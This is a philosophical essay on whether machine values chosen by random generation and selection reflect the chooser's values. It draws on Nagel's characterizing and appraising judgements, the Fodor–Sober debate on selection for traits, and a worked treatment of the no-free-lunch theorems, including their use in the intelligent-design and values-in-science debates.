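In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, Ernest Nagel (1961) answered the claim that social science can't avoid value judgements by distinguishing two senses of the term. A *characterizing* value judgement is an estimate of how far something fits a recognized type, while an *appraising* value judgement expresses approval or disapproval of something.

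Nagel's example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, and the normal number varies with age and altitude, so an investigator has to weigh the evidence before making the characterizing judgement that an animal is anaemic. Saying that anaemia is undesirable because it weakens the animal is an appraising judgement. An investigator can make the characterizing judgement without the appraising one, but cannot consistently deplore an animal's anaemia without first judging that the animal is anaemic.

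Premise 4 is persuasive partly because it can be read as being about either characterizing or appraising judgements. Someone who applies a criterion does have to judge whether candidates meet it, and the engineer does this with every function or writes a program to do it. But these are characterizing judgements, and they don't reveal what the engineer cares about. The conclusion that the surviving functions carry the chooser's values follows only if premise 4 is about appraising judgements, so that whoever chooses a criterion approves of what passes it.

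Read that way, the premise has exceptions even when a person chooses the criterion freely. Suppose a researcher thinks a machine that avoids A would be dangerous and wants to know how such a machine behaves. The researcher keeps only the functions that reject A and runs them in a sealed simulation. The researcher chose this criterion but disapproves of every function that meets it. The choice rests on an appraising judgement that the knowledge is worth having, but the content of that judgement is very different from that of the surviving functions.

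Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse the two senses. Nagel notes that a physicist who calls a pump inefficient or a clock inaccurate is usually both describing and disapproving. Evolutionary search has the same problem, because terms like "fitness", "improvement" and "the best candidate" sound like praise. The best candidate in a run is the one with the highest score, and the score may measure something worthless.

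However, merely applying a standard can involve appraisal in one way that Nagel discusses. Suppose a manufacturer tests a new batch of medicine on a hundred guinea pigs, and three fall seriously ill. The batch may be toxic, or the three animals may have been unlucky. Selling a toxic batch endangers lives, while scrapping a safe one costs money. Lowering the risk of one error generally raises the risk of the other, so the experimenter has to decide which error is worse and how much risk of it to accept. The resulting statistical rule presupposes an appraising judgement. Nagel denies that this happens in every inquiry, since a physicist estimating the probability of some energy exchange in atoms may have nothing at stake beyond doing honest work.

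The engineer's position is closer to the manufacturer's. With eight functions, it is clear which ones approve C, but the engineer may be able to find out what a large program approves only by running trials, and the results may be misleading. The engineer then has to decide how many trials are enough. If the customer's specification doesn't cover this, the engineer's view of which mistakes matter will affect which functions are selected.

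### Whether selection for a trait needs a mind

So far, the toy and natural selection have counted as having a standard but no evaluator. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini dispute this for natural selection. If they are right, only a mind or a law could supply the fact that Darwin's theory needs to identify which trait was the standard.

Their argument depends on traits that always occur together. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. Biologists say that there was selection for pumping and none for thumping. Sober lays the argument out in steps:

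1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, some statements about what would have happened in other circumstances must be true, for example that pumping would still have spread if hearts had been silent.
2. These statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions or if there are laws about which traits win.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the creature and its surroundings.

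Therefore, it is false that there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. The problem doesn't arise with Granny, because her intentions determine what she would do if the plants with elaborate roots stopped selling.

Sober accepts the first and third steps. On the fourth, he cites Fisher's sex-ratio model, which generalizes about when there will be selection for a trait and supports claims about what would have happened in other populations. The model is arguably a mathematical truth, and some people think that laws have to be empirical. But Sober argues that if only empirical generalizations count as laws, then the second step is wrong, because a mathematical model can support these counterfactual claims without being a law.

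Sober also rejects the idea that selection for a trait is mysterious. A trait is selected for if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, so which traits were selected for is an ordinary causal question. A biologist can ask how well an animal would do if its heart pumped silently or thumped without pumping. If two genes always occur together in nature, experimenters can disable each one separately in a laboratory. The experimenters have minds, but the causes they discover existed before the experiment.

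The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar reply. If dark colouring helps moths reproduce and some other trait of the dark moths makes no difference, causation already distinguishes the two traits, and biologists need no additional mechanism. They also took the argument to imply that there is no fact about which of two linked traits increases reproduction.

In replies added to the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that view preposterous and deny ever holding it. They agree that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success, and that scientists can discover it. They object that the theory of natural selection can't account for this fact. According to them, the theory describes only correlations between traits and reproduction, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with reproduction.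 They add that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", one can't explain a trait's success by saying that it was selected for, any more than one can explain why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor.

The charge of emptiness seems to fail. Biologists want to explain why a trait is common now, and their explanation is that it caused earlier organisms to leave more offspring, which inherited it. A trait could have increased the number of offspring without being common now, for instance if it weren't heritable. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini do have a point about correlations, as the covariances calculated above show. But Price's equation only describes statistical relationships, and biologists can add causal information to it.

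Much of this dispute does not arise for randomly generated functions. Fodor concedes that a sieve like Sober's selects for shape, because the way the sieve works determines what can get through. A computer program that keeps and deletes functions is a mechanism of this kind, so it has a standard even when nobody is thinking about it. One can usually identify that standard by reading the code, or by changing a candidate and running the program again.

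If Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were entirely right, natural selection would have no definite standard without a mind or a law. Premise 4 still would not follow, because the mind would only have to aim at a trait, as the engineer does for the customer, and would not have to approve of it.

The distinction between breeding and natural selection is also less sharp than the argument requires. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a breeder is one more part of the environment that affects which organisms reproduce. Human decisions can even select for something that everyone involved wants to avoid, as when heavy antibiotic use in hospitals selects for resistant bacteria. People are part of that mechanism, but the standard comes from the drug's effect on bacteria, and the only relevant value judgement goes against it.

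### Norms from a history of selection

Fodor's original target was theories that try to derive something like a purpose from selection. The best known are the accounts of biological function by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. Unlike the sieve, these accounts could support the proposal to find machine values, because if they are right, a mindless process can create norms.

On these *selected-effects* accounts, the function of a trait is whatever earlier versions of the trait did that caused them to be copied. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners to reproduce. Pumping is therefore what Millikan calls the heart's *proper function*, while thumping is a side effect. A heart that can't pump still has this function because of its ancestry, which is why it counts as malfunctioning. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs.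 In Millikan's example, the function of sperm cells is to fertilize eggs, even though almost none of them do.

Something similar could apply to a reward function. Suppose an evolutionary search in the grid world of Singh and colleagues keeps copying a reward function because it punishes thirst, and thirsty agents can't eat. On Millikan's and Neander's view, punishing thirst could become the function of that part of the program. If a later mutation made it reward thirst instead, the program would be malfunctioning. The designer may never have thought about thirst, so the search would have produced a standard of correctness that nobody wrote down. A defender of the proposal could argue that values can begin this way without a chooser.

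The objection is that a norm of this kind gives no one a reason to care about it. A tapeworm uses hooks on its head to hold on to the wall of its host's gut. If a hook fails to grip, it is malfunctioning, but neither the host nor a doctor has reason to regret this. People who use contraception prevent parts of their bodies from doing what past selection favoured, and pointing this out is not in itself a criticism of them. In Nagel's terms, "this hook is malfunctioning" is a characterizing judgement. It compares the hook with a standard set by its history, but doesn't settle whether anyone should want the hook to meet that standard.

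This is a problem for anyone who wants to use Millikan's theory to justify a machine's values. It doesn't really refute Millikan, who uses "norm" for a measure from which things can depart and does not claim that people ought to follow such norms. An agent trained on the reward function will act on its rewards, so it will have values in the thin sense. But it would act on them just as readily after the mutation, when they no longer serve their function. The history of the rewards makes no difference to the agent, and people who have to live with it may have no reason to care about the rewards or their history.

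### Adopting the result

Premise 1 is true of every process that keeps candidates because of their properties. Such a process has a criterion, even if nobody chose it or could state it. A lottery has no criterion, but on average it keeps each kind of candidate in the same proportion as the generator produced it, so a designer who uses a lottery still depends on the choice of generator.

Premise 4 is false as a general claim about criteria, but it can be restated as a claim about people who use them. Suppose someone sets up a search, leaves it running, and later installs the surviving function, 011, in a machine. The search did not choose 011, any more than the toy chooses the green balls. But the person chose to start the search and to install its result, when they could have thrown the result away or built no machine. "The program picked it" may correctly describe where 011 came from, but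 it doesn't explain why a machine is now acting on it.

If the person promises in advance to install whatever comes out, they still make the choice, only earlier, and it covers every function that might survive. With a fair lottery over the eight functions, for example, they accept a one-in-four chance of a machine with no preferences. If they instead keep the right to reject a result, their standard for rejecting it becomes part of the retention rule, and that standard does come from them.

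A choice isn't always a value judgement, but someone who wants to justify installing 011 has to argue that it was better than installing the alternatives, which is an appraising judgement. That judgement need not be about A, B or C. The person may have no opinion about those outcomes and think only that machines should have values nobody picked. In that case the machine's aims differ from the person's values, and the objection's conclusion does not follow.

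## The no-free-lunch theorems

Premise 3 of the objection relies on the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the first, about learning from examples, in 1996, and he and William Macready published one about search in 1997. Roughly, all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

We can prove both theorems on the eight functions over A, B and C. So far these functions have been candidates for a machine's values, but in the theorem about search, each one is a problem to solve. A program isn't told which of the eight it has been given, and it tries to find an approved outcome by checking one outcome at a time.

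### Search

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a compact statement of the theorem. Let *X* be a finite set of points to search and *Y* a finite set of values. A target function *f* gives each point in *X* a value in *Y*. In the example, *X* contains A, B and C, and *Y* contains 0 and 1. A search method *a* checks one point at a time and never repeats a point, but it can use all the values found so far to decide where to look next. After *m* checks it has produced a sequence of *m* values, V(*f*, *m*, *a*). A performance measure *c* turns this sequence into a number, such as the number of checks it took to find a 1. Then, for any two methods *a* and *b*, any *m*, any *c* and any number *k*,

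Σ δ(*k*, *c*(V(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*k*, *c*(V(*f*, *m*, *b*))), summed over all functions *f* from *X* to *Y*.

Here δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the target functions on which a method scores exactly *k*. For any *k*, this count is the same for every method.

The table shows this for two methods that look for a 1 among the eight functions.

| First 1 found at | Checking A, then B, then C | Checking C, then A, then B |
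| --- | --- | --- |
| Step one | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| Step two | 010, 011 | 100, 110 |
| Step three | 001 | 010 |
| Never | 000 | 000 |

The functions differ, but the counts are the same for every method. Whichever outcome a method checks first, four of the eight functions approve it. The other four include every combination of values for the two remaining outcomes, so two of them approve whichever outcome the method checks next. Of the last two functions, one approves the final outcome and the other, 000, approves none.

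The same holds for any other performance measure. If a method runs until it has checked every outcome, the sequence of three values it finds identifies the target function, because anyone who knows the method can work out which outcome it checked at each step. The eight functions therefore produce eight different sequences. Only eight sequences are possible, so every method produces each of them exactly once. Since the score depends only on the sequence, every method gets the same set of scores across the eight functions.

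The mathematician Meester uses the same eight functions in a 2009 article on simulated evolution. For the function 001, checking A and then B fails to find the 1, while checking two outcomes at random finds it with probability 2/3. But averaged over all eight functions, both methods find a 1 with probability 3/4.

Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, points out that choosing a function uniformly at random from all possible functions is the same as drawing each point's value independently, so the values found so far don't help predict the next one. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another, and thinks there is little more to the theorem than that.

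A search method can perform no better than random and still find something good, so the theorem doesn't imply that search is hopeless. If *n* of the |*X*| points in *X* are good enough, every method needs an average of (|*X*| + 1)/(*n* + 1) checks to find one. With a million points of which 1% are good enough, that is about 100 checks. Thomas English, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006), notes that 916 checks are enough to find, with 99.99% certainty, a point better than 99% of all points, however many points there are.

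### Learning from examples

In the theorem about learning, a program is given the values of a function at some points and has to predict the rest. Suppose the program is told that the function approves A and rejects B. Only the functions 100 and 101 fit, and they differ on C. If both are equally likely, any prediction about C has a 50% chance of being right.

The general proof works by counting functions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions with *n* possible inputs and *k* possible values. After *m* observations, each of the *n* − *m* unseen inputs could still have any value, which leaves *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions. Fixing the value at one unseen input leaves *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of these, whichever value we pick. Each value at that input is therefore equally common among the functions that fit the observations.

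For example, let the inputs and values be the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and suppose a program is given *f*(4) = 4, *f*(8) = 8 and *f*(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values for *f*(0). Most people would guess that *f*(*x*) = *x*, and so that *f*(0) = 0. But *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 also fits, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it gives *f*(0) = 9. Calling this function contrived would express a preference we had before seeing the data.

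In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) illustrate how strange it is to weight all functions equally. If all functions from days to colours are equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to cross-validation. Researchers often use this procedure to choose between learning methods. They train each method on part of the data, test it on the rest, and pick the one that does best. Averaged over all target functions with equal weight, picking the one that does worst would lead to equally good predictions about new cases.

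### When the theorems hold

The theorem about search doesn't require equal weight on every possible function. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if it contains the same functions after any shuffle of the inputs. Swapping A and B turns 100 into 010, so a closed set that contains 100 must also contain 010 and, by a similar swap, 001. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

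Shuffling the outcomes never changes how many approvals (1s) a function assigns. The eight functions therefore form four groups: 000 alone, the three functions with one approval, the three with two, and 111 alone. A closed set contains all or none of each group, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight functions have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets in total, so about 6% are closed.

In general, the number of groups is the number of ways to divide |*X*| points among |*Y*| values, which is the binomial coefficient C(|*X*| + |*Y*| − 1, |*X*|). With four outcomes instead of three, only 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, and with five, only 63 of more than four billion are. Igel and Toussaint report that for large enough spaces the share falls toward zero doubly exponentially, meaning that even the number of digits in the odds grows exponentially. A set of problems picked at random would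 almost certainly fail the condition.

Nobody picks problems that way, however, so the closed sets could still be the ones that matter in practice. Igel and Toussaint argue that they usually aren't. In real problems, some points are usually neighbours and others aren't, and functions often can't change too sharply between neighbours or have too many separate peaks. Shuffling the points breaks up the neighbourhoods, so sets with such limits are generally not closed.

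Our example shows how a limit of this kind helps a search. Suppose that A, B and C lie in a row, and that the target's values can change at most once along it. This rules out 010 and 101 and leaves six functions, which we take to be equally likely. Checking A first finds a 1 in 100, 110 and 111. If A is 0, the target must be 000, 001 or 011. Checking C next finds a 1 in two of these, while checking B finds a 1 in only one. A program that checks A and then C therefore finds a 1 for five of the six functions, while one that checks A and then B does so for four. This advantage is a free lunch that comes from knowing that the values can change at most once.

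The functions don't have to be equally likely for the theorem to hold. Igel and Toussaint prove that all methods perform equally if and only if functions in the same group have the same probability. The generator that draws the number of approved outcomes first meets this condition, because it gives each function that approves one or two outcomes a probability of 1/12. The chance of finding a 1 within two checks falls from 3/4 to 2/3, but it is still the same for every method.

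*Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) shows that one practical class of problems isn't closed under permutation, so the theorem's condition fails, but notes that this guarantees only that some performance measure separates some pair of methods. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tried all 24 orders of checking four points on all 16 functions with values 0 and 1, and the results matched the theorem. Sroka then built two new collections of problems by adding and subtracting the original functions, and some orders did consistently better than others on these. The designer of a set of test problems can therefore influence which method wins without meaning to.

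### Weighting by program length

One natural alternative to equal weights is the program-length distribution described earlier, which makes functions with shorter programs more probable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) proves that this distribution always creates a free lunch if the search space is large enough.

The example uses functions that approve exactly one point. A short program of fixed length can compute the function if that point is the first in the list. If it is an arbitrary point among a million, the program typically has to specify its position, which takes about 20 bits. Both functions belong to the same group because each approves one point, but they have very different probabilities. The condition for the theorem therefore fails, and it makes sense to check the first point early.

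However, the free lunch is small. Everitt and colleagues had expected that favouring simple functions would make search much easier, since equal weights put most of the probability on patternless functions. But needle-in-a-haystack functions, which return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, are also fairly simple, and they are hard to search because each 0 gives no hint of where the 1 is. If all positions are equally likely, finding it takes (|*X*| + 1)/2 checks on average. These functions keep a fixed share of the total probability however large the space is, so the expected number of checks still grows in proportion to the number of points, even for methods that no computer could run. Everitt and colleagues add that the constant may be tiny, so the result has little practical importance and one method may still be far better than another.

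For learning, Lattimore and Hutter prove that under a similar distribution some method makes fewer mistakes than guessing, if there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them are in the training data. If every observed value is 1, their method predicts 1 everywhere else, which gives it an advantage because "always 1" is a very short program. They call this result extremely weak, and they doubt that even the best method would do well with badly chosen examples. Suppose the inputs are the four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111 and the function returns the first digit. A method that has seen only the first eight strings has seen only zeros as outputs, so the simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for every remaining string. If the examples were chosen at random, the simplest function that fits would probably be the right one.

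### What Wolpert thinks the theorems are for

Wolpert describes the uniform distribution over functions as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He agrees that the world doesn't give all functions equal weight, or at least never meant to claim that it does, so this objection alone isn't enough to dismiss the theorems.

The central result for Wolpert is a formula that separates the method from the world. If P(*f*) is the probability of facing target function *f*, and D(*f*) is the probability that a given method reaches a certain score on *f*, then the method reaches that score with a probability of

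Σ P(*f*) · D(*f*), summed over all target functions *f*.

The values of D depend only on the method and the performance measure, and the values of P only on the world. A method does well if it tends to score high on the functions that are likely to come up. In the row example, checking C after A is a good method because P is zero for 010 and 101. If these two were the only possible targets, the program would do better to check B after A, since it would then always find a 1 within two checks.

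Choosing a method requires knowing how the distribution of real problems differs from uniform, not just that it does. Wolpert also proves a theorem that averages over probability distributions instead of functions. If every possible distribution counts equally, all methods again perform equally well on average, so a method that does better than another for some distributions must do correspondingly worse for the rest.

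English reaches a similar conclusion in a preface correcting the 1996 paper whose loose summary of the theorems appeared earlier. The original paper said that optimizers carry prior information about the problems they suit. English now calls this incoherent, because a search method only has a bias toward checking some points before others, and that bias may or may not match the problem. A person can learn about a problem and build a suitable method, but the method itself is no justification for using it. English adds that showing the theorems don't apply to a real problem doesn't justify any particular bias, though it suggests that a justification may be possible.

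### Can experience supply the missing assumption?

An obvious answer to Wolpert is that we know from experience what real problems are like. Two 2026 papers examine whether that answer is enough.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning which problems to expect is itself a learning problem. Suppose a program has seen several complete target functions and wants to predict the next one. If we treat the series as one large function that maps each position to the target function at that position, the counting proof applies again. Among the large functions that match the targets seen so far, each possible next function appears equally often.

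They extend this to evolution with a toy model that closely resembles the proposal to find machine values. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day, all the creatures face the same number, and only those whose function returns it unchanged survive. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all survivors handle those three correctly. If the initial population contained every function in equal proportion, only one in 19 of them survives a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance, because selection on the first three numbers doesn't favor functions that handle the others correctly. If simple functions were more common at the start, as Ebtekar and colleagues think they would be in nature, the survivors could do much better.

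The same would happen to a designer who tests candidate values on a few outcomes. Of the four functions that approve A, only two approve B. How the functions that pass the test behave in untested cases depends on the generator, as it did for the networks that classified digits.

Sterkenburg asks whether some method could avoid the problem by learning every pattern that a computer could produce. An argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method can. For any program that assigns a probability to the next digit of a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence by running the program, but the program never learns to predict it. *Solomonoff induction*, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight,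 does learn every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of Solomonoff induction anyway. In their version, programs can consult all the information the learner already has, so a program counts as short if it can be short with the help of, say, the whole internet. This is meant to answer the complaint that program length depends on an arbitrary choice of language, because programs can use any language the learner knows. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the data. They claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better, not that their method will predict accurately. That is a good reason to use the method as an ideal of prediction, but the method still rests on a preference for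 what is accessible to the learner.

### Dembski's argument against evolution

The theorems became known outside computer science through an argument about natural selection. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), William Dembski, a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, used them to argue that evolution couldn't have produced complex organisms without a designer. Häggström and Meester both summarize the argument, which goes roughly like this:

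1. Evolution is a search among DNA sequences for the few that produce complex organisms.
2. These sequences are so rare that a blind search would almost certainly never find one.
3. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no search method is better than blind search when we average over all fitness functions.
4. Evolution could therefore succeed only if its fitness function happened to suit its way of searching.
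5. Finding a suitable fitness function is at least as hard as finding the sequences themselves, so an intelligent designer must have supplied it.

Dembski calls the difficulty in the fifth step the *displacement problem*. He suspects that someone has smuggled the information about complex organisms into the fitness function. The objection to finding machine values by random generation is similar, since it also traces the result of a selection process back to whoever set it up.

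Häggström accepts the second step. A human genome has about three billion base pairs, and he puts the chance that a random sequence of that length produces a complex organism at no more than 1 in 10^1000. But he objects to how the argument uses the theorem, and he divides the argument into two cases, depending on whether a uniform draw from all possible fitness functions is a realistic model of nature.

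The uniform model, under which evolution would fail, is unrealistic because it makes the fitness of each DNA sequence independent of the fitness of all others. Under this model, changing a single letter in the genome of a healthy person would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and given how often human DNA mutates, we would all be dead. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. Häggström calls this clustering, and it is why it helps evolution to continue from organisms that are already doing well. Richard Wein had made essentially the same point in the TalkOrigins Archive's *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*.

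Dembski can reply that if the uniform model is wrong, a designer must have arranged the clustering. Häggström finds this inference silly. There is no reason to expect fitness functions in nature to be uniformly distributed, and uniform distributions rarely describe physical or biological systems well. We would also expect clustering if similar causes tend to have similar effects. Many single-letter mutations make no measurable difference because most human DNA doesn't code for anything, and biochemistry can explain that without a designer.

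Häggström uses a thought experiment to argue that the uniform average isn't the fairest way to treat all fitness functions when we don't know which is real. Suppose that biologists measured the fitness of a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences, with each pair far from the others, and found that the two members of a pair almost always had nearly the same fitness. Anyone would conclude that the fitness function is clustered. Under the uniform model, however, we would learn nothing from these measurements about the remaining sequences, and would still expect their fitness to be completely disordered. The model is hardly neutral if it rules out learning from such evidence.

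Wolpert views the uniform distribution as a mere tool, which also undermines the third step. Wolpert separately objected that the theorems don't cover species that evolve together. Häggström thinks that objection fails because one could easily devise a similar theorem for coevolving species, and it would be just as irrelevant to real biology.

A reply from the biologist Thomas Schneider seems weaker. Dembski wrote that evolutionary algorithms do no better than blind search unless a programmer has carefully tuned them. *Does the information increase if there is no selection?* (Schneider Lab, 2002) tests this with ev, a program that simulates evolution. Without selection, the digital organisms gained 0.11 bits of information on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with about 4 bits with selection. This shows that selection produced the gain. But the theorem concerns the average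 over all fitness functions, and ev uses only one, so someone who thinks the programmer supplied the information could accept the result.

According to The Panda's Thumb's *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), at least one defender of Dembski's approach later conceded that a fitness function smoother than expected by chance would give evolution some of the information it needs. The defender still doubted that this was enough to account for biology but admitted to having no proof.

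### Programmers and their targets

Meester agrees with Häggström about biology but thinks that part of Dembski's worry applies to computer simulations. In one of Meester's examples, a program searches for the word YES among all three-letter strings. A string gets 1 point if its first letter is right, 2 if its second is and 4 if its third is, so a total of 5 means that only the second letter is wrong. The program keeps the correct letters, replaces the others and soon finds YES.

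Meester makes the same criticism of a well-known simulation that Richard Lenski and colleagues published in 2003. Small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processing time, and those that could perform certain logical operations received more of it. Some eventually performed complicated operations in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. Meester argues that a search can reach such a special target only if someone has carefully fitted the method to the fitness function with the goal in mind, and that the simulation therefore can't show how complexity arises in nature without a goal.

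This is right about the fitness function but goes too far about the method. The program that finds YES would find any of the 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings equally well if someone changed the scoring to match. Only the fitness function favours YES over other words. The method relies on the general assumption that each letter contributes separately to the score. An assumption like that could hold in nature without any goal, as Häggström's clustering does.

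A search for machine values clearly has a programmer. If the programmer wrote a fitness function that rewards approving A, no theorem is needed to explain why the survivors approve A. But like the engineer who works to a customer's specification, the programmer need not think that approving A is good.

### Two readings of premise 3

According to premise 3, the theorems show that no way of choosing is better than another without prior assumptions. "A way of choosing" could mean a method for finding functions that satisfy a given criterion, or it could mean the criterion itself.

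The theorems support the premise if it is about methods. To apply the theorem about search, let the points in *X* be the candidate functions, and let the target function *f* be the score that the criterion gives each candidate. In the grid world described earlier, the points are the 3,240 reward functions, and the score is the average fitness of the agents that learn from them. No method of searching these reward functions is better than another if we average over every possible way of scoring them. A designer who expects evolutionary search to work well must therefore assume something about the scores, for instance that small changes to a reward function usually cause small changes in fitness.

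The theorem about learning similarly supports the claim that a designer who has tested a function on A and B needs an assumption to predict what it does with C. The philosopher Ravit Dotan argues that such assumptions depend on moral or practical values, which the theorem alone does not show.

But the objection needs premise 3 to be about criteria, because it has to rule out the reply that one criterion might be the best. The theorems don't support this reading. They compare methods by a performance measure already chosen, and they average over target functions without ranking them. A criterion that rewards approving A and one that rewards rejecting A are two different target functions that count equally in the average, but it doesn't follow that they are equally worth using. The proof that no order of checking is best for both would be the same whether A were a cure for malaria or a nuclear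 war.

Applying the theorems one level up, to methods for finding a good criterion, would still leave open where the scores should come from. The criteria would become the points to search, and each would need a score.

If no criterion is better than another without prior assumptions, the reason must be something other than the no-free-lunch theorems. A defender of the objection could argue that calling one criterion better than another is already a value judgement. That would be a claim about what "better" means, and its plausibility doesn't depend on what Wolpert and Macready proved.

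## Whether no-free-lunch theorems make the choice between functions value-laden

The no-free-lunch theorems support part of premise 3, because nobody can predict what a function does in untested cases without making assumptions. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such assumptions are values. If they are, even a purely technical choice between functions would be a value judgement, and the objection to finding machine values by random selection would have mathematical support.

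The dispute relies on a distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. An *epistemic value* is a feature, such as accuracy, that people prize because it helps them reach true beliefs. Other values, such as fairness or profit, are *non-epistemic*. According to the *value-free ideal*, only epistemic values should influence which hypotheses scientists accept, though other values may influence what they study. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialize in the subject that this ideal is untenable. One argument against it involves the no-free-lunch theorems, though most do not.

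### Dotan's argument

Critics of the value-free ideal often take their examples from politically loaded fields such as social science. As Dotan, in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, points out, a defender can reply that the scientists in these examples were merely imperfect, or that theoretical fields are different. A mathematical theorem about all learning methods would avoid both replies. Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, therefore argues roughly as follows:

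1. If we assume nothing about a problem except that a hypothesis must fit the data so far, all hypotheses have the same expected error.
2. So accuracy cannot favour one hypothesis over another.
3. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, get their support from accuracy, so they cannot decide the matter either.
4. Something has to decide, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

Therefore, non-epistemic values are essential to choosing between hypotheses.

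The first premise relies on the theorem about learning. In the earlier example of a function that approves A and rejects B, either prediction about C has an expected error of 1/2 if both values are equally likely. Dotan gives the values equal weight to express that we assume nothing about the regularities we hope to discover. Someone could object that nature is more regular than equal weights imply, but Dotan thinks they would then have to justify that assumption.

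### The cube factory

The philosopher Bruce Rushing objects to the first premise. Rushing argues that equal weights are a very strong assumption, and that using them to represent ignorance just applies the principle of indifference.

Rushing adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 cm, and Reggie, a data scientist who works there, knows nothing else about their sizes. One customer asks how likely a cube is to have a side of at most 1 cm. There are two possible labels, yes and no, so Reggie gives each a probability of 1/2. The next customer asks about the area of a face and divides the possible areas into four ranges: up to 1 cm², 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. Reggie gives each range 1/4. A third customer divides the possible volumes into eight ranges of 1 cm³, and Reggie gives each 1/8.

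But a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when its faces have an area of at most 1 cm² and its volume is at most 1 cm³, so Reggie has given the same event probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

Reggie could avoid the contradiction by giving equal weights only to ranges of side length. The smallest cubes would then have a probability of 1/2, and the three larger ranges of area would share the other half, so the ranges of area would no longer have equal weights. Preferring side length to area is an assumption about the cubes. Rushing concludes that Dotan faces a dilemma. Equal weights lead to contradictory probabilities if we assume nothing, but privileging one description is itself an assumption, which removes the reason for using equal weights.

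Dotan could respond that we privilege a description because of our non-epistemic values. Rushing answers that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Someone who wants to predict the sizes of cubes can prefer a description because they think it represents the cubes accurately.

Rushing's example undermines the idea that making no assumptions leads to equal weights. It doesn't refute the no-free-lunch theorems, which start from a fixed set of inputs and values. Wolpert (2021) stresses in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorems don't only concern equal weights on functions. But the theorem that averages over probability distributions gives every distribution equal weight, so the same difficulty applies to the weights on distributions.

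### Methods, hypotheses and models

Another objection to the first premise is that the theorems are about methods rather than individual hypotheses. In *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) deny that the theorems imply that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. A method's score is averaged over many possible problems, while a scientist usually wants to compare hypotheses about one problem. If the actual function is 101, the hypothesis 101 is right about C and the hypothesis 100 is wrong, however well any method does on other problems.

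This objection seems to depend on Rushing's argument. With equal weights, every hypothesis that fits the data has the same expected error on C. Without equal weights, we have only the weaker result that every learning method fails on some problems where another method succeeds. That result doesn't imply that the hypotheses about a particular problem are equally likely to be true.

Sikorski and Liu also use automated science as evidence that the value-free ideal is achievable. A system from 2004 called Robot Scientist can propose hypotheses, design and conduct experiments, and interpret the results. They argue that it uses only epistemic values when it constructs and tests hypotheses. The example gives their view some support but doesn't settle the question, since people designed the system and we can't learn all the designers' reasons by watching it work.

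Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald explain how a learning method can be justified despite the theorems. Many standard methods need both data and a *model*, which the user supplies. In the simplest case, the model is a set of hypotheses. One such method, *empirical risk minimization*, picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data.

Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one source, and that the model contains *H* hypotheses. A standard result in learning theory is that

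(2/*ε*²) · ln(2*H*/*δ*)

examples are enough for the chosen hypothesis to have an error rate within *ε* of the best one in the model, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If we want to be within 0.1 with 95% probability, about 1,150 examples are enough for eight hypotheses and about 3,500 for a million.

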